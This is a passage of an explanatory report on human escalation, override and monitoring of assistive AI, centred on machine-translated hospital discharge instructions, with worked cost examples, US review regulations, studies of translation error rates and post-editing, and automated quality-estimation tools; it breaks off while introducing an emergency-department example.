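# Human escalation, override and performance monitoring in deployed assistive AI systems

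## How escalation, override and monitoring are meant to work

Assistive AI systems translate, interpret, flag, score or advise, and a person then acts on their output. For example, a nurse may give a patient a leaflet that software has translated, or a judge may read a risk score before setting bail. The person, or the organisation behind them, remains responsible for the result. Three safeguards are meant to keep the system's mistakes from doing harm. Escalation passes a case from the system to a person, and can be started by the system, its operator or the member of the public using the service. An override is a person's decision to reject or change the system's output. Post-deployment monitoring measures how the system performs and how people use it once it is in service.

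Researchers and regulators usually group escalation, override and monitoring under "human oversight", which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity that reduces risk, and judge it by whether it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

### One leaflet

Suppose a hospital gives patients a leaflet to take home after surgery, and some of them have limited English proficiency, the US legal and medical term for speaking, reading or understanding English less than very well. In the UK, more than a million people speak English poorly or not at all, according to the Patient Information Forum (PIF). Its guide for producers of health information accepts machine translation as one option if it comes with human safeguards and validation. The leaflet needs translation, which produces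 written text that somebody can check before it is used, whereas interpreting deals with live speech and leaves no time for that check.

*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of the field, warns that fluent machine translations can hide omissions and mistranslations, including mishandled doses. For example, the English might tell a patient to stop a blood thinner for two days, while the translation says two weeks. This is a clinically impactful error, meaning a translation error judged likely to delay care, impair care or harm the patient. The patient would struggle to notice it because they can't check the translation against the English.

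If a leaflet mistranslates "two days" as "two weeks", escalation might catch the error, either because the software scores the sentence as doubtful and sends it to a translator or because the patient finds two weeks odd and phones the ward. The translator then overrides the machine and restores "two days". The law requires this kind of review for some medical texts. The hospital also monitors the system by asking translators to grade a monthly sample of issued leaflets and checking how often staff changed the machine's wording. Monitoring comes too late for a patient who has already stopped the drug for two weeks, but it may protect later patients from the same error.

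### Six designs

"A human in the loop" can describe at least six arrangements, which fail in different ways. One depends on a review trigger, the rule or score that determines which outputs a person must check.

| Design | In the leaflet example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | A translator reads each leaflet before release | Cost, and hurried reading |
| Review of flagged outputs | A review trigger sends doubtful leaflets to a translator; the rest go straight out | Errors that the trigger misses |
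| Hand-over on request | A patient or nurse asks for human help | People who cannot see the error do not ask |
| Power to overrule | A nurse may change or discard the machine's text | The nurse may not look, or may not know the language |
| Power to switch off | A manager stops machine translation for one language or for all | Somebody must first notice a pattern |
| Audit afterwards | Translators check a sample of past leaflets | The harm comes before the check |

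Real services combine automated and human decisions. Large online platforms, for instance, let an algorithm filter the easy cases of banned content and pass the rest to human moderators. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) use this example to introduce the theory of such hand-overs in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

An automated system can initiate a hand-over to a person only if its developers build in a way to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists the belief that automated systems will pass unusual cases to people as a common false assumption. Without a mechanism for stopping, a system can register high uncertainty and still continue.

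The people who can overrule an AI system's output are different from those who can switch the system off, and they have different information. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist corrects one patient's report, while the clinical lead, who can see a pattern across many reports, suspends the tool for the affected conditions and tells the vendor. If the correction stays in one patient's file, the same fault can affect the next patient.

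Staff may have formal authority to escalate or override but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were authorised to override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

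### When a case is worth a reviewer's time

A hospital that cannot check everything needs some way to choose. The simplest escalation rule is to send a case to a person when

p × r × H > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains a harmful error, and r is the reviewer catch rate, the share of harmful errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. H is the cost of the harm, and c is the cost of one review.

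Without review, the expected loss is p × H. With review, the hospital pays c, and the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses is p × (1 − r) × H. Review therefore reduces the expected loss by p × r × H and costs c. If H is 100, c is 2 and r is 0.7, the threshold for p is 2 ÷ 70, or about 2.9%. Any leaflet with a higher chance of a harmful error should go to a translator.

Mozannar and Sontag trace this line of work to Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. If a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and declining always incurs a loss of c, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This is the rule above with H set to 1 and a reviewer who never errs. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an expert who is sometimes wrong. If asking adds no loss of its own, the machine should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*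 (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

The inputs all vary. p depends heavily on language: Martos and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), found clinically impactful errors in 7% of AI-translated sections in Spanish and 92% in Somali. On the illustrative costs above, even the Spanish error rate exceeds the threshold for review, so the hospital should leave a section unread only if it can reliably tell that the section is safer than average. H varies within a single leaflet. A 1% chance of a wrong dose may well be worth a translator's time even if a 10% chance of garbled parking directions is not.

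The threshold also depends on the catch rate, r. At r = 0.2, review is worthwhile only when the chance of harmful error is above 10%, and at r = 0 it is never worthwhile. The rule also slightly overstates the benefit of review because it leaves out the errors reviewers introduce. If the translator spoils one good leaflet in a hundred, with equally bad consequences, the threshold rises from 2.9% to about 4.2%.

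### A thousand leaflets

Now take 1,000 machine-translated leaflets, of which 50 contain a harmful error. The figures are invented for illustration.

The review trigger has a sensitivity, the share of true problems flagged, of 80%, so 40 of the 50 bad leaflets go to a translator. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 leaflets, so translators review 135 in total. The trigger's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true problems, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Translators catch 28 (70%) of the 40 bad leaflets they review, and the other 22 of the 50 reach patients.

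The trigger missed 10 of those 22, and the other 12 got past a translator who had been given the leaflet because something might be wrong with it.

The table below shows the effect of improving each figure by ten percentage points while the others stay the same. Total cost is 100 for every error that reaches a patient plus 2 for every review.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients | Total cost |
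|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 135 | 28 | 22 | 2,470 |
| Sensitivity 90% | 140 | 31.5 | 18.5 | 2,130 |
| Catch rate 80% | 135 | 32 | 18 | 2,070 |
| Wrong flags 0% | 40 | 28 | 22 | 2,280 |
| Review of everything | 1,000 | 35 | 15 | 3,500 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The catch rate matters most, but only slightly more than the trigger's sensitivity. The number of errors caught is 50 × sensitivity × catch rate, so raising the lower of the two rates helps more, and here that is the catch rate. A perfect reviewer would still let 10 errors through, compared with 15 for a perfect trigger. Wrong flags don't directly affect the number of errors caught, but they waste time, and translators who keep opening sound leaflets may begin to skim. If that halved the catch rate to 35%, 36 errors would reach patients instead of 22.

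A better translation system can make this worse. If only 10 leaflets in 1,000 had a harmful error and the trigger stayed the same, translators would open 107 leaflets to find 8 of them, a positive predictive value of about 7%. The EDPS warns that reviewers become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare.

The 80% and the 10% also depend on where the hospital sets the trigger's cut-off. A lower cut-off flags more errors but also more sound leaflets. To compare scores without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A trigger that guessed would have to flag about 80% of all leaflets, or 800, to catch 80% of the errors. Some real triggers do little better. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) tested several automated methods for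 finding machine-translated radiology reports that needed review, and their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. The test covered only 30 reports, so these values are imprecise, but the worked example assumes a better trigger than the ones tested.

### Why a reviewer lets errors through

Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should lead one to reject it. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow a machine that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment with prescribing software, found both. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support, which included both missing and false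 alerts, raised them by 86.6%. This matters for any design in which people review only flagged outputs, because they may take the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

Expertise only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated, these percentages do not carry over to a working clinic, but the drop in accuracy in both groups is hard to dispute.

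Human review can also work well. In studies of clinical notes drafted by speech recognition, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record* (2026), a review of such tools. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is absent.

A catch rate depends on the task, interface and workload, so a hospital cannot use one from another study, but it can measure its own. The EDPS recommends as a model Threat Image Projection, a method used in X-ray security screening. Software inserts fictional threats among the real images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. A hospital could similarly plant known errors in leaflets, provided it removes them before release.

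### Drift, and what the log does not contain

A safeguard that works at first may later fail because of drift, a change over time in the data, the people served, the practice around a system or the system itself that alters its performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) that people use "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" for much the same thing. Distinguishing the causes of drift is useful because they call for different repairs.

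A deployed system's inputs can change, as when a hospital opens a new ward whose leaflets are full of abbreviations that the translation system handles badly. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same. For example, a score that predicts readmission partly from length of stay becomes less accurate once the hospital starts sending everybody home earlier. The software itself can change too, sometimes without notice. Seibold and colleagues recorded the date of translation because the commercial translator they used, DeepL, does not expose a fixed model version for each request. A hospital using the same service would have trouble telling whether the model had changed since the previous month.

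Deployed systems therefore need continued monitoring, but monitoring practice is immature. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. They found few validated methods, difficulty in scaling up human review as systems spread, and uncertainty about what anyone should do when monitoring detects an anomaly.

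The hospital's own log is also incomplete. In the worked example, it contains the 28 errors that translators corrected but not the 22 that got through, so the hospital cannot work out its sensitivity or its catch rate from the log alone. Montreuil and colleagues deal with a related problem in their algorithm, which receives an expert's answer only after paying for it. If the algorithm stops asking an expert, it gets no new evidence about that expert.

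The remedy is to audit many of the leaflets that nobody flagged. In the example, the 865 unflagged leaflets contain 10 errors, and a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about three times in ten.

### What would count as evidence

Neither the presence of a human reviewer nor how often they agree with the system is good evidence that oversight works. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and warns that adding a human does not by itself achieve this. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool is right that often or that the officers had stopped judging for themselves. A high override rate is just as ambiguous until someone checks whether the overrides were correct.

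Comparing final results shows whether an assistive system helps. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should judge an assistive algorithm by its effect on the human decision, since accurate advice can still lead to poor choices. They cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 studies that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm. People with the algorithm did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and algorithms together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

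That standard is demanding, and it mixes two questions. The first is whether an override is a useful safeguard, which requires comparing the system with a person who can overrule it against the system alone. The second is whether the hospital should have bought the system at all, which requires comparing assisted staff with unassisted staff. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, or pass both. In McLaughlin and Spiess's own experiment, a simulated hiring task, the best design assumed that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure, and the assisted participants did better than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone.

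The most important result for the leaflet is whether patients stop the blood thinner for two days. Briva-Iglesias observes that evaluations tend to grade the text and neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. A practical reason for this is that serious harm is rare, so a hospital would have to follow a great many patients to see a difference. A catch rate measured with planted errors is a reasonable substitute, as long as nobody mistakes it for the outcome itself.

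## Machine-translated discharge instructions and the duty of human review

Hospital discharge instructions list the medicines patients should take at home, what they should avoid and which symptoms should bring them back. US hospitals often provide these only in English. About 28.5 million people in the country had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. A machine can translate the instructions in seconds, but federal rules usually require a human translator to review the result.

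### What the rule requires

The duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, which bars discrimination in health programmes. It applies to nearly every hospital, clinic and insurer in the US, as Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, explain. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the current regulation in 2024. Under paragraph 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

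- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A sheet with a drug dose on it meets the second condition and probably the third. A legal analysis in the National Law Review concludes that many healthcare documents are likely to meet at least one. In effect, the regulation requires review based on the kind of text, regardless of the language or the quality of the machine's output, so a Spanish sheet and a Somali one are treated the same.

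HHS did not define "critical". Deeana Jang, a civil rights attorney interviewed by Haynes for the California Health Care Foundation, said this leaves each health system to decide when it needs a qualified person (*AI and Language Access in Health Care*, 2026). The paragraph also sets no method, minimum time or acceptable error rate for the review, so a translator who only glances down the page would seem to meet the requirement as well as one who compares every sentence.

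HHS requires the reviewer to be a qualified translator. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, and must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any specialist vocabulary the text needs. A nurse does not qualify just by reporting that they are fluent.

HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from December 2024, allows human review to come after a machine translation is used in an emergency. For example, if a medical technician must treat somebody urgently and no other language help is available, machine translation may be reasonable while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output "as soon as practicable". The letter also says that hospitals should warn patients about possible errors when they hand out a machine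 translation that did not need review.

Hospitals should be careful about relying on that letter. It is guidance and does not bind the public. The regulation's emergency exceptions cover unqualified interpreters, such as a relative, but not unreviewed machine translation. The HHS Office for Civil Rights has since withdrawn some of its guidance documents in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*, so a hospital would need to confirm that the letter still stands.

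### Where the rule stands now

The review requirement was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026, although federal policy on language access had changed considerably. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the US and revoked an order from 2000 on access to federal programmes for people with limited English. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance that April, and in July it issued new guidance recommending that agencies narrow their language access resources (Harvard EELP, *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources*, 2025).

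None of this removed the hospitals' duty. The executive order and the Justice Department's memorandum apply only to federal agencies, according to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*. That organisation campaigns for language access, but KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* also concludes that Section 1557 remains in effect. Hospitals may lose federal help, however, because agencies can now scale back their own language resources.

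In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rest, including the protections based on national origin, which include the language provisions. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law. The department's Title VI regulations therefore no longer prohibit a practice merely because it unintentionally harms one group more than another.

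The July change could affect enforcement of the review requirement, even though it amends the Title VI regulations and the requirement belongs to the separate Section 1557 regulations. A hospital that skips review probably does so to save time or money, so proving an intent to discriminate would be hard.

California's bill AB 1242 proposed a stricter definition of "translation" that would have excluded machine output unless a qualified translator "reviews and appropriately revises" it. According to the legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025), a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, effectively ending its chances for the 2025–2026 session. Its definitions applied to language services at the state's health and human services agency, so it would not have directly governed most hospitals. An existing state law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human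 has reviewed, but does not require human review.

### The Seattle study

The best evidence on the errors a reviewer would have to catch comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared machine and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that the hospital issued in 2023 and 2024. Martos and colleagues had each set translated both ways into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali, then divided the text into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words.

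Two other professional translators per language graded the translations. They first practised together on six sets of instructions, then split the sections. They did not know which version came from the machine, and the same person graded both versions of each text. One of the four scores was for severity, from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care). The researchers counted severity scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful.

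The graders' examples include an instruction to check the position of a feeding tube, which was translated as "test tube", and a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery, which became "changes in poetry". They also include a sheet that omitted the advice to take rescue medication. A parent might realize that "changes in poetry" was a mistake, but nothing in the translated sheet would show that the medication advice was missing.

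| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: machine | Same: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: machine | Same: professional | Catch rate needed to match professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% | 67% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% | 62% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts. In Somali, 136 machine-translated sections had a clinically impactful error, compared with 19 professionally translated ones. To match the professional level, a reviewer would have to correct 117 of the 136 (86%) without introducing errors into any sound sections.

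In Spanish, machine and professional translations each had errors in 10 of the 148 sections, but the machine translation errors were spread over 8 of the 34 instructions and the professional ones over 4. That gap could easily be due to chance, though with only 34 instructions, the study could also have missed a real difference.

The professionals' error rates are surprisingly high. A commercial vendor produced these translations through its normal process, yet in Chinese one section in five contained an error that a colleague judged to affect care. Strict grading may explain part of this, because a single unintelligible word in a list of warning signs counted as such an error. Each section had only one grader, so comparisons within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages. Despite the blinding, graders may sometimes have recognised machine translations by their style.

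Even so, the figures raise doubts about a rule that relies on professional translators to make machine output safe. A translator who leaves out a line when translating might also overlook a missing line when checking. This doesn't necessarily follow, because checking is a different task. A fresh reader can spot slips that the writer misses, but may also overlook errors in a fluent draft. Martos and colleagues did not test reviewers, so their study does not show what share of errors reviewers catch.

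Whether the regulation requires review depends on who produced the draft, which is odd given these figures. It doesn't require a second person to check professional translations, although 20 of the 34 professionally translated Chinese instructions had at least one clinically impactful error. It does require a reviewer for the machine's Spanish translations, which had the same section error rate as the professionals'.

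### Would a newer model have done better?

The Seattle team tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system. They had also considered a large language model, the more general technology behind ChatGPT, and compared the two on only two sets of instructions per language. The language staff preferred Azure's output, and the hospital's informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content.

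The team then tried to improve the chosen system by giving it the hospital's own professionally translated documents: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese version improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, the language in which the system most needed improvement.

Large language models have since done very well at translating discharge instructions into Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed them. One reviewer marked down one translation for its rendering of "concussion", but the group then accepted the term as a regional variant. The final count was therefore no unacceptable translations in 100,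 which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study did not compare the translations with professional ones.

Results in other languages are less consistent. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot, but none from ChatGPT-4. The test used only four sets of instructions, so the ChatGPT-4 result is based on twelve translations.

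The review *Beyond translation* reports that another study, by Kong and colleagues, found more than 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, about 89% were accurate with GPT-4 and 80% with Google Translate. These rates look much better than Seattle's partly because they measure accuracy by sentence, a smaller unit. If one sentence in ten is wrong and errors fall independently, a four-sentence section has a 34% chance of containing at least one error.

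All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have replaced them. The Seattle error rates therefore probably overstate what a hospital would see today, perhaps by a lot, and should not be used to predict the rate for Somali in 2026. But improvement in Spanish is a poor guide to how much Somali has improved, so a hospital would have to test each language it offers.

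### Post-editing, step by step

Hospitals that follow the review rule usually turn to post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine draft instead of starting from a blank page. It typically works like this:

1. A clinician writes the instructions in English, and a member of staff sends them to the translation system.
2. The system returns a complete draft.
3. The translator compares each English sentence with its translation, looking for missing or added content and for wrong numbers, drug names and negatives.
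4. The translator corrects the draft, or retranslates a sentence from scratch if that is quicker than repairing it.
5. The translator reads the finished text without the English, as the patient will, and releases it.

The third step provides most of the protection, but it is also the easiest to shorten. A hurried translator can skip to the fifth step, find that the text reads well, and approve it even though it has omissions.

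Medical researchers often call human review of machine translations "human in the loop". Briva-Iglesias prefers "post-editing", arguing that "human in the loop" dehumanises the person doing the work, and points out that translation researchers already knew the practice saved time.

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of workflows. The 20 source texts, written by doctors at a children's hospital, averaged 75 words. For each of six languages, GPT-4o translated every text, a professional translated it from scratch, and a different professional post-edited GPT-4o's draft. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

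| Language | GPT-4o alone, compared with professional | Post-edited, compared with professional | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Arabic | Worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much worse | Better | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Somali | Much worse | Similar overall | 3.9 | 21.0 |

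Post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. Evaluators preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, the mean quality score was 2.4 for GPT-4o alone, 3.6 for the professional translation and 3.9 for the post-edited version. This is good evidence that a translator can turn a poor draft into a good translation.

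Surprisingly, the worst drafts did not always take the longest to fix. Post-editing saved hardly any time on the poor Armenian drafts. But GPT-4o's Somali was also among its worst output, and the post-editor spent only 3.9 minutes on each text, less than half the time that the much better Spanish drafts took. Evaluators then rated the post-edited Somali below the professional version on fluency and on adequacy, which measures whether the translation preserves the information.

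The Somali post-editor may have worked too fast and left errors in, although the Arabic post-editing took even less time with no drop in overall quality, and translators differ in speed. The pattern is a reason to check the Somali texts more closely, but it does not prove that the review failed.

Brewster and colleagues also measured average ratings, which are a weak guide to rare, serious errors. A set of 20 translations can average 4.5 even if one gives the wrong dose. The researchers did not count how many of GPT-4o's harmful errors the post-editors removed, so the study gives no catch rate. The evaluators agreed only moderately in most languages. The results suggest that post-editing can match ordinary professional work on overall quality in about half the time, but whether it is equally safe is still unknown.

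### Five to ten minutes in Los Angeles

Children's Hospital Los Angeles uses post-editing in routine care. Haynes reports that about 70% of its patients speak Spanish and that its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge, which limited them to about four discharges a day. Staff now paste the English text into a web page, software from the start-up Jaide Health produces a draft translation, and an interpreter reviews and finalises it before release. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, and all the hospital's interpreters use the software for written discharge instructions.

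Los Angeles reports cutting the time by more than 90%, a far larger reduction than Brewster and colleagues found. Their Spanish post-editors cut it by 45%, which would turn two hours into about 65 minutes.

At the pace of Brewster's Spanish translators, translating roughly 540 English words from scratch takes two hours. Reading those words and a similar amount of Spanish takes about four and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. A five-minute review would allow one straight read of both texts, with almost no time for corrections. A ten-minute review would leave about five minutes to recheck doses, dates and doubtful phrases.

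The estimate could be too harsh. The old two hours was an upper figure and may have included formatting or interruptions, the texts may be shorter than 540 words, and an interpreter who sees the same phrases every day reads them quickly. If the Spanish drafts are as good as the recent studies suggest, most sentences need no correction. Ten minutes could then be enough to check a short sheet properly. Five minutes still seems too short for a long one, and the same allowance would be much too short for a Somali draft of the quality found in Seattle.

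The hospital's evidence on translation quality is inconclusive. An internal evaluation by Jaide, the vendor, found that more than 99% of Spanish discharge summaries were "medically acceptable" and that most edits were stylistic, but Jaide has an interest in that result. A more basic problem is that the ratings come from the hospital's interpreters, who also review the translations, so a summary with a wrong dose that the interpreter missed counts as acceptable.

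Jaide's rubric separates stylistic edits from corrections of critical errors in meaning, so the hospital learns more from it than from a simple count of changes. The hospital could find out what reviewers miss by giving a sample of finished translations to independent graders, as the Seattle team did, or by testing its interpreters with planted errors.

The hospital should also monitor how it uses the time it saves. Haynes reports that this time frees interpreters for more complex cases. A less careful employer could instead raise the quota to as many as 48 discharges in an eight-hour day, at 10 minutes each, and few people could compare sentences closely for that long.

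The people reviewing these drafts are interpreters, but the federal rule requires a qualified translator. Interpreters work with speech, and a qualified translator must be proficient in writing. One person can meet both definitions, but a hospital cannot assume that its interpreters do.

### When nobody is available

Contra Costa Health, a public system in California, employs 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. They must support more than a dozen languages, and some patients speak rarer ones such as Khmu. Interpreters are scarcest at night, and staff told Haynes that emergency and maternity patients had arrived speaking languages that even the outside telephone service could not interpret.

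The county requires human involvement in all direct communication with patients, and the system is piloting software that drafts translations for people to review. Clinicians have limited discretion to make exceptions to this requirement in an emergency, for example to share laboratory results or treatment instructions when no interpreter is available.

This resembles the federal letter's allowance, but the two could differ in practice. The letter concerns urgent situations and still requires a translator to check the text afterwards. The lack of an interpreter at night is often a predictable gap in the rota. If clinicians treat every such gap as an emergency, the exception will apply most often to speakers of rare languages, for whom machine translation tends to be least reliable. If the patient has already gone home, the later check protects them only if somebody phones to correct the mistake.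 A sensible policy would log each use of the exception and record who checked the translation, when, and whether anyone contacted the patient.

Still, refusing to use machine translation has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation commonly takes several days and that 90 to 120 minutes is exceptional. The regulation requires language services to be timely as well as accurate, and even a perfect translation is little use to a parent who has to give medicine days before it arrives. Busy clinicians also use Google Translate informally, which leaves the hospital with no record of the translation and no one to review it.

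Whether unreviewed machine translation is better than the status quo depends on how harmful an unreadable sheet is compared with a flawed one. Suppose that, of 100 Spanish-speaking patients, 8 get a professional translation and 92 get English they cannot read. If all 100 got an unreviewed machine translation instead, about 24 of the sheets would contain a clinically impactful error, based on Seattle's figures for whole instructions, compared with about 1 of the 8 professional translations. The change would add about 23 flawed sheets and remove 92 unreadable ones, so it would reduce harm if an unreadable sheet is, on average, more than about a quarter as harmful as a flawed one.

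In Somali, machine translation would produce 97 flawed sheets, and the change would be justified only if an English sheet the parent can't read is at least slightly more harmful than a flawed translation. People could reasonably disagree about whether it is. A flawed translation still contains some correct advice. But parents who can't read a sheet know to ask for help, and they may not ask if they are given a mistranslation that reads smoothly.

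Post-editing makes the decision much easier. If reviewers brought the machine drafts up to the professional level, the break-even point would fall from about 0.25 to 0.12 in Spanish and from just over 1 to about 0.32 in Somali. These figures are based on an older translation system and an assumed catch rate, so the difference between the languages matters more than the exact values. Both the benefit of review and the demands on the reviewer are far greater in Somali.

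Hospitals can free up time for that work without reducing the checks. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 instructions consisted entirely of standard template text. A hospital could pay once for careful translation and a second check of each template, then reuse the translation for every patient. At the prices Haynes gives, 10 to 30 cents a word, a typical 243-word sheet would cost about $24 to $73 per language. Translators would then need to review only the passages written for a particular patient. Even these may be too many for the available staff, so researchers have tried to build tools that identify the translations most in need of human review.

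## Finding the translations that need a human

A clinician deciding whether to give a patient a machine translation usually cannot read it. For example, a doctor who speaks only English must choose between giving the patient a Chinese translation now and waiting for a translator. Researchers have built several tools to help with this choice. Some could also trigger a review or show a translator where to look first.

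### Five ways to check

Quality estimation means scoring a translation automatically, without a correct version to compare it with. Developers further train a language model that has already learned from text in many languages, using source sentences, their machine translations and the scores people gave those translations. The model can then predict a score for a new source sentence and its translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example built at Google by adapting the Gemma 3 language model to output a number instead of text.

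The score is only as useful as the human judgements behind it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which people mark every error, and a minor error generally counts for one point and a major error for five. A wrong dose then counts as much as five clumsy phrases, so a model can predict these scores well and still be poor at identifying dangerous translations.

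The clinician can also check the Chinese by back-translation, without a special model, using a translation system to turn it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Translation researchers have long distrusted this check because the second translation can introduce new errors or hide errors in the first. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) found that back-translation made people more confident in translations into a language they did not know but did not improve the translations.

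Error highlights colour the words that a model predicts are wrong, often with a different colour for each level of severity. A language model can also write a short explanation of what is right or wrong with the translation.

The fifth aid is a table of questions and answers, which *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates. A language model lists the facts in the English sentence, and a filter removes any that the sentence does not support. Another model writes roughly three questions on the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. For the leaflet about blood thinners, the question "How long should the patient stop taking the drug?" might get the answer "two days" from the original and "two weeks" from the back-translation.

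Ki and colleagues tested the method on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. Decisions to accept or reject a translation based on its AskQE score were right 75.75% of the time, compared with roughly 60% to 69% for rival scores. That lead is less impressive because a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when more than five answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time. The average text had only 3.4 questions, so that rule must have accepted nearly every translation.

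### One sentence from an emergency department

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses a sentence from real discharge instructions that shows how each aid can work or fail. The sentence gives a diagnosis of epilepsy with breakthrough seizures (seizures that occur despite treatment) and recommends resuming two drugs and adding "1 week of clonazepam bridge". A bridge is a short course of one medicine that covers the gap until others take effect.

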